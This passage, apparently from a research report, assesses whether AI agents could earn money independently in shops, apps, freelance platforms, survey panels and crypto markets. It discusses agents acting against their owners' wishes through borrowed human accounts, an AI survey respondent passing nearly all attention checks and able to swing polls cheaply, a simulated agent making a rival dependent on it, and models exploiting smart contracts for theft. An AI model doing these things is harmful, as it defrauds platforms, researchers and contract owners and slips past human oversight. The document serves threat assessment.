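| Campaign, with a model at a fifth of the cost | $169.00 | 40 |
| Headline loss | $447.00 | 106 |
| Campaign, with all prompts at list price | $1,703.00 | 402 |

The second row is realistic because OpenAI's cheapest model in the same series cost a fifth as much per token. Cheaper models make the target easier to reach, but with no new revenue, this business would have lost money even if the model had been free.

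An agent's independence depends heavily on who pays for its computing. Bottleneck Labs paid for Saul's. If Saul had paid the bill itself, it would have spent all but $2.50 of its $350 on the model, leaving almost nothing for marketing. Saul was at level 1 on Qu and colleagues' scale because a sponsor supplied everything and could switch Saul off.

### Finding customers

Writing the software was easier for agents than running the business. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, without seeing the original code. The same agents did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or the ability to model adversaries. METR's evidence included information from AI companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. Running a shop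 is a different kind of task, but it requires some of the same abilities. Choosing goods that strangers will want takes strategic judgment, and dealing with customers who haggle involves modelling an adversary, if only to a small degree. A clerk at Andon Market told Sources that the most consistent thing customers do is ask Luna for a discount.

Saul and Luna failed for partly different reasons. Saul had a product but could hardly reach anyone because websites and advertising systems blocked it. Luna could reach customers through its shop on a busy street, but it still sold very little. Better access to marketing might therefore have helped Saul, but it would not have stopped Luna from ordering too many candles.

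Luna did meet some of the same barriers online. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, lists a bank account, email, a phone system and social media among the agent's tools. But Luna could not open accounts on discussion sites such as Hacker News, even with permission. Sites have good reason to keep such agents out, since they are trying to prevent things like Saul's emails.

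The barriers will matter more as the number of agents grows. NanoCorp, a start-up that has raised $1.85 million, lets a customer describe a business and then has agents build the website, set up payment links and send sales emails. A "CEO" agent divides the work among the others. According to Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026), the company says its customers created more than 6,000 such businesses in a month, or about 200 a day. That figure doesn't include how many found a paying customer, which matters more for judging whether agents have a foothold.

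Journal du Net tested NanoCorp's platform with an invented business that checked whether AI agents could understand a company's website. NanoCorp's agent suggested finding customers through sales emails, advertisements on Meta or a report posted on X. Thousands of other agents can get the same advice. If 6,000 businesses each sent 50 sales emails a day, they would send 300,000 in total. Recipients would soon ignore them, and spam filters would soon block them. Easy entry therefore adds competitors and makes the cheapest ways to reach customers less effective. NanoCorp can still earn money from its users when their businesses fail.

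Models have improved quickly, so a shop run by the newest ones may not have these limits. Anthropic's vending machines went from losses to mostly profitable weeks in well under a year. Andon Market has since moved to a newer model, which its screen identified in December as Claude Fable 5.2. The figure beside the model's name is unlabelled, so it is unclear whether sales have improved. METR's findings are from June, and the Bottleneck run also used a model older than Fable 5.2, so the trials show what agents could not do in mid-2026.

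### Buying a business that already has customers

An agent does not have to find its first customers if someone buys it a business that already has some. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, announced in July 2026 that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and try to double that business's revenue within six months. By November it had bought three small digital businesses, which a network of agents called Steve-001 now runs. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

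*Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports mixed results. Monthly revenue has risen by 127.7% at one business, but at another it is still 3% below its level at the time of purchase. The third business is too new to judge. Skyfall supplied the figures and has an interest in making Steve-001 look good, but it probably would have left out the 3% shortfall if it were inventing results.

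The value of 127.7% growth depends on the starting revenue. It would turn $1,000 a month into $2,277, which is less than a week's computing at Saul's probable rate of $347.50 a day. At that rate, the model would cost about $10,400 a month, and a business would need to have started with about $8,200 a month for the extra revenue alone to cover it. Steve-001 may cost far less, because a small business doesn't need an agent working constantly. The extra revenue also has to cover any additional advertising and, eventually, the purchase price. A business bought for $100,000 that makes $3,000 a month after all costs takes almost three years to earn back its price.

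It is also uncertain whether the agents caused the growth. A new human owner might have achieved the same by raising prices or spending more on marketing, and Skyfall chose which businesses to buy. Only two of the businesses are old enough to judge, and one of them succeeded, which is too small a sample for a meaningful comparison. The agents have also failed in ordinary ways. During a routine website update, two of them passed the same task back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to finish it. Steve-001 eventually changed its own rules, and a coordinating agent now settles such disputes.

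Even so, an agent that takes over a business with a few hundred paying customers has an advantage that Saul lacked. GutCheck had 61 users, but almost all of Saul's goals required new ones. An established business keeps earning while the agent learns, and it comes with the reviews, search ranking and mailing list that the previous owner built. The office vending machines had a similar advantage, because people had already found customers for them, which Saul failed to do for GutCheck.

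The agents had little trouble entering the market. Albanese's "supply" predictor, the presence of weak firms that are cheap to buy, may therefore be a better guide than ease of entry to where agents will gain a foothold.

Buying a business takes money and, usually, a person who can negotiate and sign. A criminal group can supply both. An abandoned agent would need existing savings, and an agent acting against its owner's wishes would have to spend the owner's money without the owner noticing. Buying is the route that works best commercially, but it leaves a seller, a contract and a bank transfer for investigators to find.

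### Little prospect of capture

None of the agents in these trials gained any power over a market. Andon Market can't raise the price of a candle much because customers can buy one elsewhere, and Saul had trouble finding users even for a free app. In one of Andon Labs' simulations, however, Anthropic's Mythos made a rival vending business depend on it for supplies and could then dictate the rival's prices, according to Sources. Customers in that simulation had only a few sellers to choose from. Someone who bought up many competing apps could reduce competition for a while, but new apps would keep arriving, and the app stores would still control which apps could enter the market.

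The ratings are for small shops selling everyday goods and for simple phone apps.

| Point | Small shops | Simple apps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of entry | Medium: a lease and stock cost tens of thousands of dollars | High |
| Fragmentation | High | High among sellers, but they depend on very few app stores |
| Inelastic demand | Low: customers can go elsewhere or do without | Low: there are many substitutes, often free |
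| Weak regulator | Medium: permits and employment law apply, but ordinary goods attract little scrutiny | Medium: app stores do most of the checking |
| Can software do the whole job? | No: people have to stock shelves and watch the shop | Almost: it can build the app, but many marketing channels block it |
| Can money arrive without a named person? | Only in cash, which a clerk must handle | Hardly: app stores pay registered developers |
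| Who can expel a trader? | The landlord, the bank and the licensing authority | The app store, immediately, and the bank |

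## Online freelance work and paid surveys

Saul, the agent that ran an iPhone app for a day, could build software but could not find buyers. Freelance platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com largely solve that problem. Clients post a job and a budget, sellers anywhere in the world apply, and the winner delivers files over the internet. Survey panels such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk work similarly, but the job is to answer a researcher's questions for a dollar or two. Buyers in both markets rarely meet the seller, and the work involves no lifting or driving.

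Both markets are extremely fragmented. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2,259,060 contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. If those freelancers split the whole market equally, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 0.2 out of 10,000. Each freelancer averaged about two contracts a quarter, so clients are constantly choosing sellers they don't know.

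### Platforms as private regulators

The platform makes that choice tolerable for the client by checking sellers' identities, holding the client's money until the work is done, publishing ratings and deciding which sellers appear first in searches. It can also close an account without going to court. A freelance platform has more power over its sellers than New York's licensing officials had over the carters.

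A platform uses this power when doing so is profitable. Suppose it keeps 10% of every payment. A seller who completes two $200 jobs a month earns the platform $480 a year, and a client who spends $5,000 a year earns it $500, so it makes sense to expel the seller if he drives away even one such client a year. But a seller whose clients are satisfied costs the platform nothing, whoever or whatever is doing the work. Platforms therefore have a strong commercial reason to remove bad workers and a weaker one to verify the identity of good ones, at least until a government or a newspaper starts asking about it.

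### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has exploited that weakness for years. Its IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names and send their earnings to the government. Many of these are regular jobs, not small contracts on a platform, so the employers have more opportunity to check a worker's identity than someone buying a logo does.

In September 2026, federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*. The homes were "laptop farms", where helpers look after work computers for people abroad. Prosecutors also announced the arrest of two Americans accused of helping a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states, including healthcare and cybersecurity firms. Otto (2026),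 in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, reports that 14 people were charged. The Justice Department did not tell Greig whether the arrests and the raids were connected.

The group earned an average of about $43,000 per company. The headline of the Korea Daily's *North Korean Laptop Farm* (2026) gives a figure of $800 million, which cannot be this group's income and presumably refers to North Korea's whole program.

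AI tools seem to have done much of the work. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies, and that some appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. If so, some employers were already paying for an AI system's work, while a person supplied a name and attended meetings.

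The scheme still needed people inside the United States to provide identities, receive equipment and handle pay. Prosecutors say that one American, whom they did not charge, ran a shell company for this purpose. The raids found fewer than five devices per home. At that ratio, an operation with 1,000 devices would need more than 200 homes, each with at least one occupant who could talk to the police. Helpers are also the people American courts can reach. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies, to eight and a half years in prison.

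The IT workers also needed human help with money. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of laundering about $3.5 million each of the workers' cryptocurrency earnings. One of the North Koreans on the same list allegedly monitored workers in Russia to make sure they met their earnings targets.

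Arresting helpers makes the scheme harder to run but doesn't end it. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived.

### Would an agent need helpers too?

For a salaried job, an agent would need at least as much help as the North Korean programmers did, because it has no passport or address and, unlike them, no face.

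A $200 freelance project often requires only one verified account. In the simplest case, a freelancer opens an account in his own name and lets an agent do the jobs. This may be legal, though it may break the platform's rules or a promise to a client. A criminal could recruit account holders, as North Korea does. If an agent's owner died, the agent could keep working through his account until the platform asked for a new identity check or the bank closed the account that received the money.

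An agent acting against its owner's wishes is in the worst position, because it would have to persuade strangers to lend it their names, and the owner could end the arrangement by writing to the platform. Even if it covered its costs, it would reach at most level 2 on Qu and colleagues' scale, because it would still depend on an account.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

An agent with an account still has to do work that clients will pay for. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from real freelance projects. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and paid them for samples of past work, along with the client's instructions and files. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including animations, floor plans, data analysis and product designs. The median project had taken a professional 11.5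 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $632.60.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an AI agent the same instructions and files as a human professional, and human evaluators compare their work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The *RLI* paper attributes the early failures mainly to amateurish quality and incomplete work, although agents could already do some audio editing, logo design and report writing.

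That result is now badly out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), using figures from Anthropic, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, roughly twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The test excludes projects that require talking to the client and gives complete instructions for the rest, while real clients often discover what they want halfway through. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that high scores on tests like this one would not show that agents could take over a whole digital profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. A November trial supports this conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2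 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee. An agent could still gain a foothold in freelance work without meeting that standard if enough clients want self-contained jobs done.

### What a project would earn

Qu and colleagues complain that few tests measure an agent's revenue and costs together. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough attempt. In July the Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 per project and gave Fable 5 up to $150 because it was more expensive to run. If a client pays the human price for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, the agent breaks even when its success rate equals its cost divided by the price:

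| Price of project | Success rate needed at $50 per attempt | Success rate needed at $150 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (median) | 25% | 75% |
| $632.60 (average) | 8% | 24% |

At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, an attempt at a mean-priced project would bring in $261 on average, which is a profit even if the attempt costs $150. An attempt at a median-priced project would bring in $83, which covers a cost of $50 but not $150. Actual costs are probably lower, because the budgets are upper limits and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price cut. But an unknown seller usually has to charge less than an established one, and an agent that halved its price to win work would need twice the success rate to bring in the same amount per attempt.

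Besides wasting computing, failures lead to bad reviews. At a 41.3% success rate, an agent has about a 1.2% chance of satisfying all of its first five clients (0.413⁵), so a new account would almost certainly get a bad review early on. An agent could improve its odds by bidding only for work it does well, but it would have to identify that work correctly. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge overestimated the success of the two newest models it graded by a factor of more than two. An agent with similar judgment would rate much of its bad work as good and deliver it.

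Clients who judge work only by its appearance may also misjudge its quality. When asked for a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. The client would have had to open the model to see this.

Clients can use the same AI models themselves, which is a more basic threat to the agent's income. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据* (2026), a Chinese analysis of platform data, reports that Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, against 19.1% for the whole market. A client has no need to pay an agent $50 for a translation that a chatbot will do for a few cents. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more work.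 Demand is therefore shrinking for the small jobs that would suit a new agent best, and holding up better for larger ones, which usually involve more contact with the client.

### An AI survey respondent

Surveys don't require a portfolio or a conversation with a client. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers questionnaires as an invented person, with consistent opinions and a memory of earlier answers. He tested it on the checks that researchers use to find careless or automated respondents, including instructions hidden in a question, logic puzzles, and tasks that are easy for a machine but hard for most people. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

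Each completed survey cost about five cents, compared with a typical payment of $1.50. That 97% margin is far better than anything Luna or Saul achieved. But the pass rate covers only what happens inside the questionnaire. To collect $1.50 from a panel, an agent also needs an account, a supply of surveys and a payment that the panel doesn't cancel.

The effect of those limits is easy to underestimate. Suppose an account can take ten surveys a day, and the person whose name is on it wants $100. The panel pays ten days in arrears, and when it closes an account it keeps whatever it still owes. These numbers are invented, but none is extravagant:

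| | Surveys | Money received | Model | Account holder | Profit | Profit per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood's costs only, 20 days | 200 | $300 | $10.00 | – | $290.00 | $1.45 |
| With an account holder, 20 days | 200 | $300 | $10.00 | $100 | $190.00 | $0.95 |
| Panel closes the account after 20 days | 200 | $150 | $10.00 | $100 | $40.00 | $0.20 |
| Panel closes the account after 15 days | 150 | $75 | $7.50 | $100 | −$32.50 | −$0.22 |

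If panels close accounts five days sooner, a small profit becomes a loss. In the third row, the agent makes $2 a day per account. The agent in the earlier break-even example spent $16 a day on everything except its model, so it would need eight accounts at once to cover that. Because panels would keep closing accounts, it would also need about 146 account holders a year. A criminal group might manage this, but an agent on its own would struggle. Westwood measured the cheap part of the business, which doesn't include finding these account holders.

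None of this protects a survey from someone who wants to change its result and doesn't care about the payment. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. At five cents of computing each, those responses would have cost less than $3.

### The panels reply

Survey companies accept that AI respondents are possible but dispute how common they are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two later papers overstate their case and conflate different risks. One of the five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply in May.

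Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found no such infiltration yet. Gordon and another Prolific employee co-wrote the study, and Prolific has an obvious interest in the answer, though Natalia Pinzón, an outside specialist in survey integrity, called the work rigorous. The two sides are mostly measuring different things, because Westwood showed what an agent can do and the panels are estimating how many agents are doing it. A low count today would be consistent with the arithmetic above if account checks take away most of the profit. The count may not be low on panels that check less carefully.

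Pinzón considers organized human fraud the broader problem, and there is good evidence for this. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman reports that apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. He also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts on Facebook. This trade matters for agents too, because it means that the account holder in the table already has a market price and that panels were failing to tie accounts to people before AI respondents existed.

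Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) argues that solutions exist. Verasight sells surveys, so alarm about other companies' respondents could also bring it business. Verifying respondents' identities as well as checking their answers is the remedy most likely to work against agents, since Westwood's agent has made the answers a poor test. This would raise the cost of each respondent, and some honest people would refuse to show a passport for a $1.50 payment.

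### When every application is well written

Freelance clients face a similar problem before they hire anyone, because an AI model can now write a careful application in seconds. Such an application used to be a useful sign of a good worker, since it took time to write and workers who had read the job description properly were more likely to be worth hiring.

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) measured how closely applications on Freelancer.com matched the job. Before AI writing tools, employers were willing to pay considerably more for a worker whose application was well tailored, but afterward they were not. In a simulated market where written applications carried no information, the most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs than before the tools, and the least able fifth won 14% more.

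*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied what happened when Freelancer.com gave some workers a tool that drafts cover letters. The tool made letters fit the job better and won its users more replies. But after the tool was introduced, the link between a well-fitted letter and a reply weakened by 51%, and employers paid more attention to workers' past jobs. The study found no evidence of a change in wages or in how often jobs were filled. This doesn't contradict the simulation, because the same number of jobs can go to worse workers. But it suggests that employers could adapt as long as the platform gave them better evidence than a letter.

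It is less clear how long work histories will remain useful. In the Upwork categories most exposed to AI, Siddiq and Zhang found that profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% worse at predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better predictor. Demand in those categories also fell by about 7%. The fall in predictive power is modest, and clients may simply have decided that anyone with a chatbot could do the job.

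If clients rely on work histories, a new agent will wait a long time for its first good job, and the platform that stores the histories becomes harder for anyone to leave. If clients choose by price, an agent with low running costs can win work immediately, but so can other such agents, and prices would then fall towards the cost of computing, as in the earlier example of the waste cartel without an enforcer. In either case, an agent is unlikely to earn a lasting rent.

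### Agents that hire people

AI agents can also be the buyers. On RentAHuman, an agent can hire a person to run an errand or attend a meeting. Sites like this often advertise how many people have signed up to be hired, but that number doesn't measure how many jobs agents have paid for.

The business trials included a few real transactions. Luna hired two people for its shop, and Saul paid for 50 app testers at $1.99 each. Both agents found willing people quickly. They had more trouble choosing tasks worth paying for and checking that people did them, which are also problems for human employers.

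An agent that needs human help to hold an account could in principle hire someone, but this would be expensive and fragile. Unlike a person hired for a single errand, an account holder has to remain willing for as long as the account is open, and each one can keep the money, ask for more or report the arrangement. Sites that match agents with people can also spot and block a suspicious request before anyone accepts it.

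### How much the gatekeeper offsets

A strong platform is better at stopping AI agents from capturing the market than at keeping them out entirely. An operator would need almost 5,000 accounts, each under a name that passed the platform's checks, to control even a tenth of those in Siddiq and Zhang's sample. The operator still could not raise prices much, because the remaining sellers would undercut it and many clients could do the work themselves with a chatbot. But the platform can raise its fee for everyone at once. It could also offer its own agents and rank them above human sellers, which is a more plausible way for AI to capture this market than outside agents taking it over.

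How well a platform can keep an agent from gaining a foothold depends on who is behind the agent. An agent with no human behind it should fail the identity check. An agent whose owner has a genuine account and picks suitable work can probably earn a modest income now, given the latest Remote Labor Index scores, and the platform has little reason to object while clients are happy. In that case, the platform only partly offsets the ease of entry. North Korea's record suggests that sellers who hide their identity can last for years if they have enough human helpers.

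| Point | Freelance projects | Paid surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of entry | High with a human account holder, low without one | High with a human account holder, low without one |
| Fragmentation | High among sellers, low among platforms | High among respondents, lower among panels |
| Inelastic demand | Low: clients can use AI themselves | Low: researchers can switch panels or run fewer surveys |
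| Weak regulator | Medium: platforms police bad work better than hidden identity | Medium to high: checks vary, and good answers no longer prove a human |
| Can software do the whole job? | Often, for self-contained projects; less so where clients want to talk | Yes, once it has an account |
| Can money arrive without a named person? | Hardly: platforms pay verified accounts, though the name may be borrowed | Hardly, but people buy and sell accounts |
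| Who can expel a trader? | The platform, immediately | The panel, immediately, and it may withhold payment |

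## Crypto markets

Crypto markets are easier for an AI agent to enter than phone apps or freelance work. Cryptocurrency networks don't require a passport, which a freelance platform can demand to keep agents out. Anyone who can generate a pair of cryptographic keys can hold money, pay for services, issue a new currency and trade at any hour, and software can do all of this as easily as a person can.

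Most agents have earned very little from it, though, and the money they use is easier to freeze than crypto's reputation suggests.

### A key in place of a passport

A private key authorizes payments out of a crypto wallet, and a matching public key produces the address where others send money. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that an agent can create both keys as soon as it starts running and then begin trading, without a sponsor or a government's approval. Xu advocates making agents the economic peers of humans, but this technical point is uncontroversial.

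Blockchains also suit the tiny payments that software makes. Xu puts one card company's minimum fee at $0.30 plus a percentage. An agent that pays a tenth of a cent for one answer from an AI model would owe at least 300 times that amount in fees.

Issuing a token, the unit of a new cryptocurrency, takes little more effort than opening a wallet. Most tokens run on a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, a research team working with Anthropic, report that 73,542 new token contracts appeared on Binance Smart Chain alone in six months of 2025, or about 400 a day. The free toolkit ElizaOS offers an agent that issues tokens and publicizes them.

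No single body can shut down crypto markets. Marino and Juels (2026) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that a government could halt a transaction only by controlling most of the computers that keep the ledger. Normally, no one can reverse a payment or alter a contract once it is on the blockchain.

### What companies can still freeze

Most agents that pay their own bills use stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and keeps at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The contracts behind the main stablecoins let the issuer block an address and freeze its funds. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that 99.6% of the value on the most widely used payment system for agents was in one stablecoin, USDC. Circle, which issues USDC, could therefore freeze almost any balance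 on that system.

An agent could hold a currency that has no issuer, but its reserve would then be exposed to price swings. An agent that costs $40 a day to run, as in the earlier break-even example, can run for 30 days on a $1,200 reserve held in stablecoins. If it holds the reserve in a currency that loses half its value, it can run for only 15.

Exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money are the other main point of control. Many governments require them to identify their customers, though Marino and Juels note that some enforce this poorly. An agent that runs a shop needs ordinary money for rent and wages. But Qu and colleagues list services that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and cloud companies are starting to accept it too. An abandoned agent that pays for nothing but computing might never have to use an exchange. Identity checks at exchanges are therefore a bigger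 obstacle for a criminal who wants to spend the profits than for an abandoned agent.

### Finding the agents among 138 million payments

The most widely used system for agent payments is x402, which the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests something from a website, such as data. The website replies with a price, and the program signs a payment. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and pays the network fee.

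*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a Chainalysis count of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The analytics company's cumulative count had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are funding continuing work. It also suggests that most of these agents depend on outside funding rather than their own earnings.

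The number of payments is a poor measure of trade because facilitators cover the fees, so a fake payment costs the sender almost nothing. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to June 2026. It traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went afterward. It classed a payment as fictitious if a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated inside a closed group of wallets, and as internal if the payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group but the group was not completely closed.

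By this method, 21% of the payments were fictitious, 64% were internal, and 15% went to a recipient outside the payer's group. Some internal payments may be innocent, since a company that manages wallets for many customers would also fund them from one account. By value, the fictitious payments made up 54%, which leaves at most $20.3 million of real trade. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service listed in the main public catalog. Most recipients are anonymous, so the amount of real trade could be anywhere between those two figures.

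Even a real purchase may not come from an AI agent, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge tried to separate purchases by agents from those by scripts in data from three blockchains. He first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. He then applied a loose test and a strict test for behavior typical of an agent, such as paying varied small amounts.

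| x402 payments, May 2025 to September 2026 | Value |
|---|---|
| Everything recorded | $52.7 million |
| After removing likely tests and fake trade | $25.6 million |
| Probably by agents, loose test | $1.9 million |
| Probably by agents, strict test | $154,000 |

The strict test would miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price, so the lower figure may be too low. Both figures are tiny for a payment system whose supporters include Visa, Mastercard and Google.

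Some published figures are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment in August that used the same kind of signature as x402, including many unrelated to x402. A single contract that moves money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the total. Bitquery puts the agents' share on Base and Polygon, another blockchain, at about $57,000, but its breakdown gives that amount for one repeating cycle of payments on Polygon alone. Adding a single busy wallet on Base would bring the agents' share to roughly $112,000, which is still very small.

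Sellers on this system rarely earn enough to keep an agent running. The median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August, while an agent costing $40 a day would have needed $1,240. Fewer than 6% of the sellers that received any payment in July received one in August, but about three quarters of those with at least ten payments in July were still trading a month later. There were only about 1,300 sellers in this second group, and probably far fewer have an established business, since ten payments of a cent each total only ten cents.

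Control over payments is far more concentrated. Bitquery found that 20 wallets relayed 90% of the payments on Base, and that one other wallet had funded all 20 in identical instalments. If the 20 were independent and equal, they would contribute 405 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If they have one operator, as the funding suggests, that operator alone contributes 8,100. This would be a real case of the hidden common ownership that 100 agent-run companies could create. The operator does not appear to charge for relaying, so its dominant position earns no visible rent. It would gain real power only if sellers found it hard to switch to another facilitator.

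### Truth Terminal and the price of attention

The best-known case of an agent making money from crypto is Truth Terminal. In 2024 its wallet held GOAT, a meme token, meaning that its price depends on jokes and publicity instead of a business. Marino and Juels recount that the agent began promoting GOAT after people told it about the token, and the value of its holding rose to more than $1 million.

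Software cannot legally own property, so although news reports called the agent a millionaire, the tokens must have belonged to a person or a company, most likely the agent's developer.

The holding was also worth less than its market price implied. Many crypto exchanges are smart contracts that hold a pool of two assets and keep the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool contains 500,000 tokens and $500,000, so that each token costs $1. An agent with a million tokens appears to have $1 million. If it sells them all at once, the pool will contain 1.5 million tokens and therefore:

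500,000 × 500,000 ÷ 1,500,000 = $166,667

The agent receives the other $333,333, a third of the apparent value, and the price drops to 11 cents. These numbers are invented, not GOAT's, and an agent that sold slowly to new buyers would receive more. But the $1 million was a valuation from 2024, and a meme token's price can fall to almost nothing if people lose interest.

Truth Terminal is a poor model for later agents because part of its appeal was novelty. Hundreds of new tokens appear each day on one blockchain, so another agent praising a token is unlikely to make news. Few tokens find buyers. Among 23,500 recent tokens that had traded in September 2025 and had published their code, Xiao and colleagues found that only 2,849 (12%) had at least $1,000 available for trading.

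Agents earn more modest sums from attention outside crypto. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is roughly 10 cents a post and $29 a day, which would not cover the $40 agent's costs.

Issuing a successful token doesn't capture the market either, because the issuer can't stop anyone from launching another token, and buyers can switch to that one within minutes.

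### Trading against faster programs

Marino and Juels point out that an agent can watch prices, wallets and social media all day and act on what it finds faster than a human. But agents would also compete with specialized programs that already watch the same prices and respond in a fraction of a second, so comparing them only with humans is misleading.

Suppose a token costs $100 on one exchange and $101 on another. A program that buys 1,000 tokens on the first and sells them on the second makes $1,000 before fees. These trades push the two prices together, so a slower trader may find no profit left. An AI model that takes three seconds to respond will usually be too slow. It could write a fast trading program, but so could its competitors, and established trading firms have better connections and more capital.

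Capital matters because the margins are thin. If an agent makes 0.1% per trade after fees, it has to trade $40,000 a day to earn $40. An agent with $350, the amount Saul had for its app business, would have to turn over its whole balance about 114 times a day without a bad trade.

Crypto trading is unusual among these markets because it is easy to enter, yet the winners may still keep profits that competition would normally remove. A newcomer can open a wallet in seconds, but matching the fastest trader is much harder, and when traders race to exploit the same price gap, the second-fastest earns nothing. If AI agents ever capture part of the crypto market, a few very fast agents owned by well-funded firms are more likely to do it than many small independent ones.

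Slower strategies, such as judging whether a news story will move a price, would make better use of an AI model's abilities, but thousands of other traders can give the same story to the same model. Qu and colleagues list trading among the ways an agent might support itself, though they concede there is little evidence of agents doing so for long by any method. Manfred, the agent with its own company, had not begun trading when its developer announced it.

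### Theft at a profit of $109

Smart contracts can hold large sums with nobody watching, and a flaw in one may let a stranger take the money. In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues published a study of whether AI agents could profit from such thefts. They ran all their tests in simulation.

The researchers' first sample was 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models together exploited 207 of them, for a simulated $550.1 million. This figure doesn't measure potential income, because the researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw and the models may have read about the older thefts in training. For thefts after the models' training data ended, the total was $4.6 million from 19 contracts, two of which accounted for 92% of it.

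A second sample, of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, gives a better idea of the earnings. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each contract once.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of running the model | $3,476 |
| Contracts it could rob | 2 |
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 |
| Profit | $218 |
| Profit per theft | $109 |

This is a return of about 6%, before counting other computing costs, the difficulty of laundering the money or the risk of prison. It also assumes that nobody else steals the money first. The larger of the two thefts was worth about $2,500, so losing the smaller one would have turned the profit into a loss of nearly $1,000.

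While the researchers were arranging a rescue for one contract, an anonymous volunteer recovered the money at risk and returned it to its owners. A thief took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the agent found its flaw.

Costs are falling quickly. Over four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful theft fell by 70%. If GPT-5's search became 70% cheaper, it would cost about $1,040 and make a profit of about $2,650. But competitors' costs would fall too, and they would be looking for the same flaws. A thief who repeated the search the next day would pay again and probably find almost nothing new, so a steady income depends on how quickly people publish new flawed contracts.

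Defenders can use the same models, and at these prices they have an advantage. The thief in this experiment had to pay $1,738 for each flaw found, because nearly all the contracts were sound or beyond the model's ability. A developer has only one contract to check, at an average of $1.22 per check, so even a hundred checks would cost $122. The advantage is greatest before release, because developers often can't change a contract afterward. It also depends on developers being attentive. The researchers tried to warn the developers of both flawed contracts, but got no answer from one and found no way to contact the other.

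### Results from 2026

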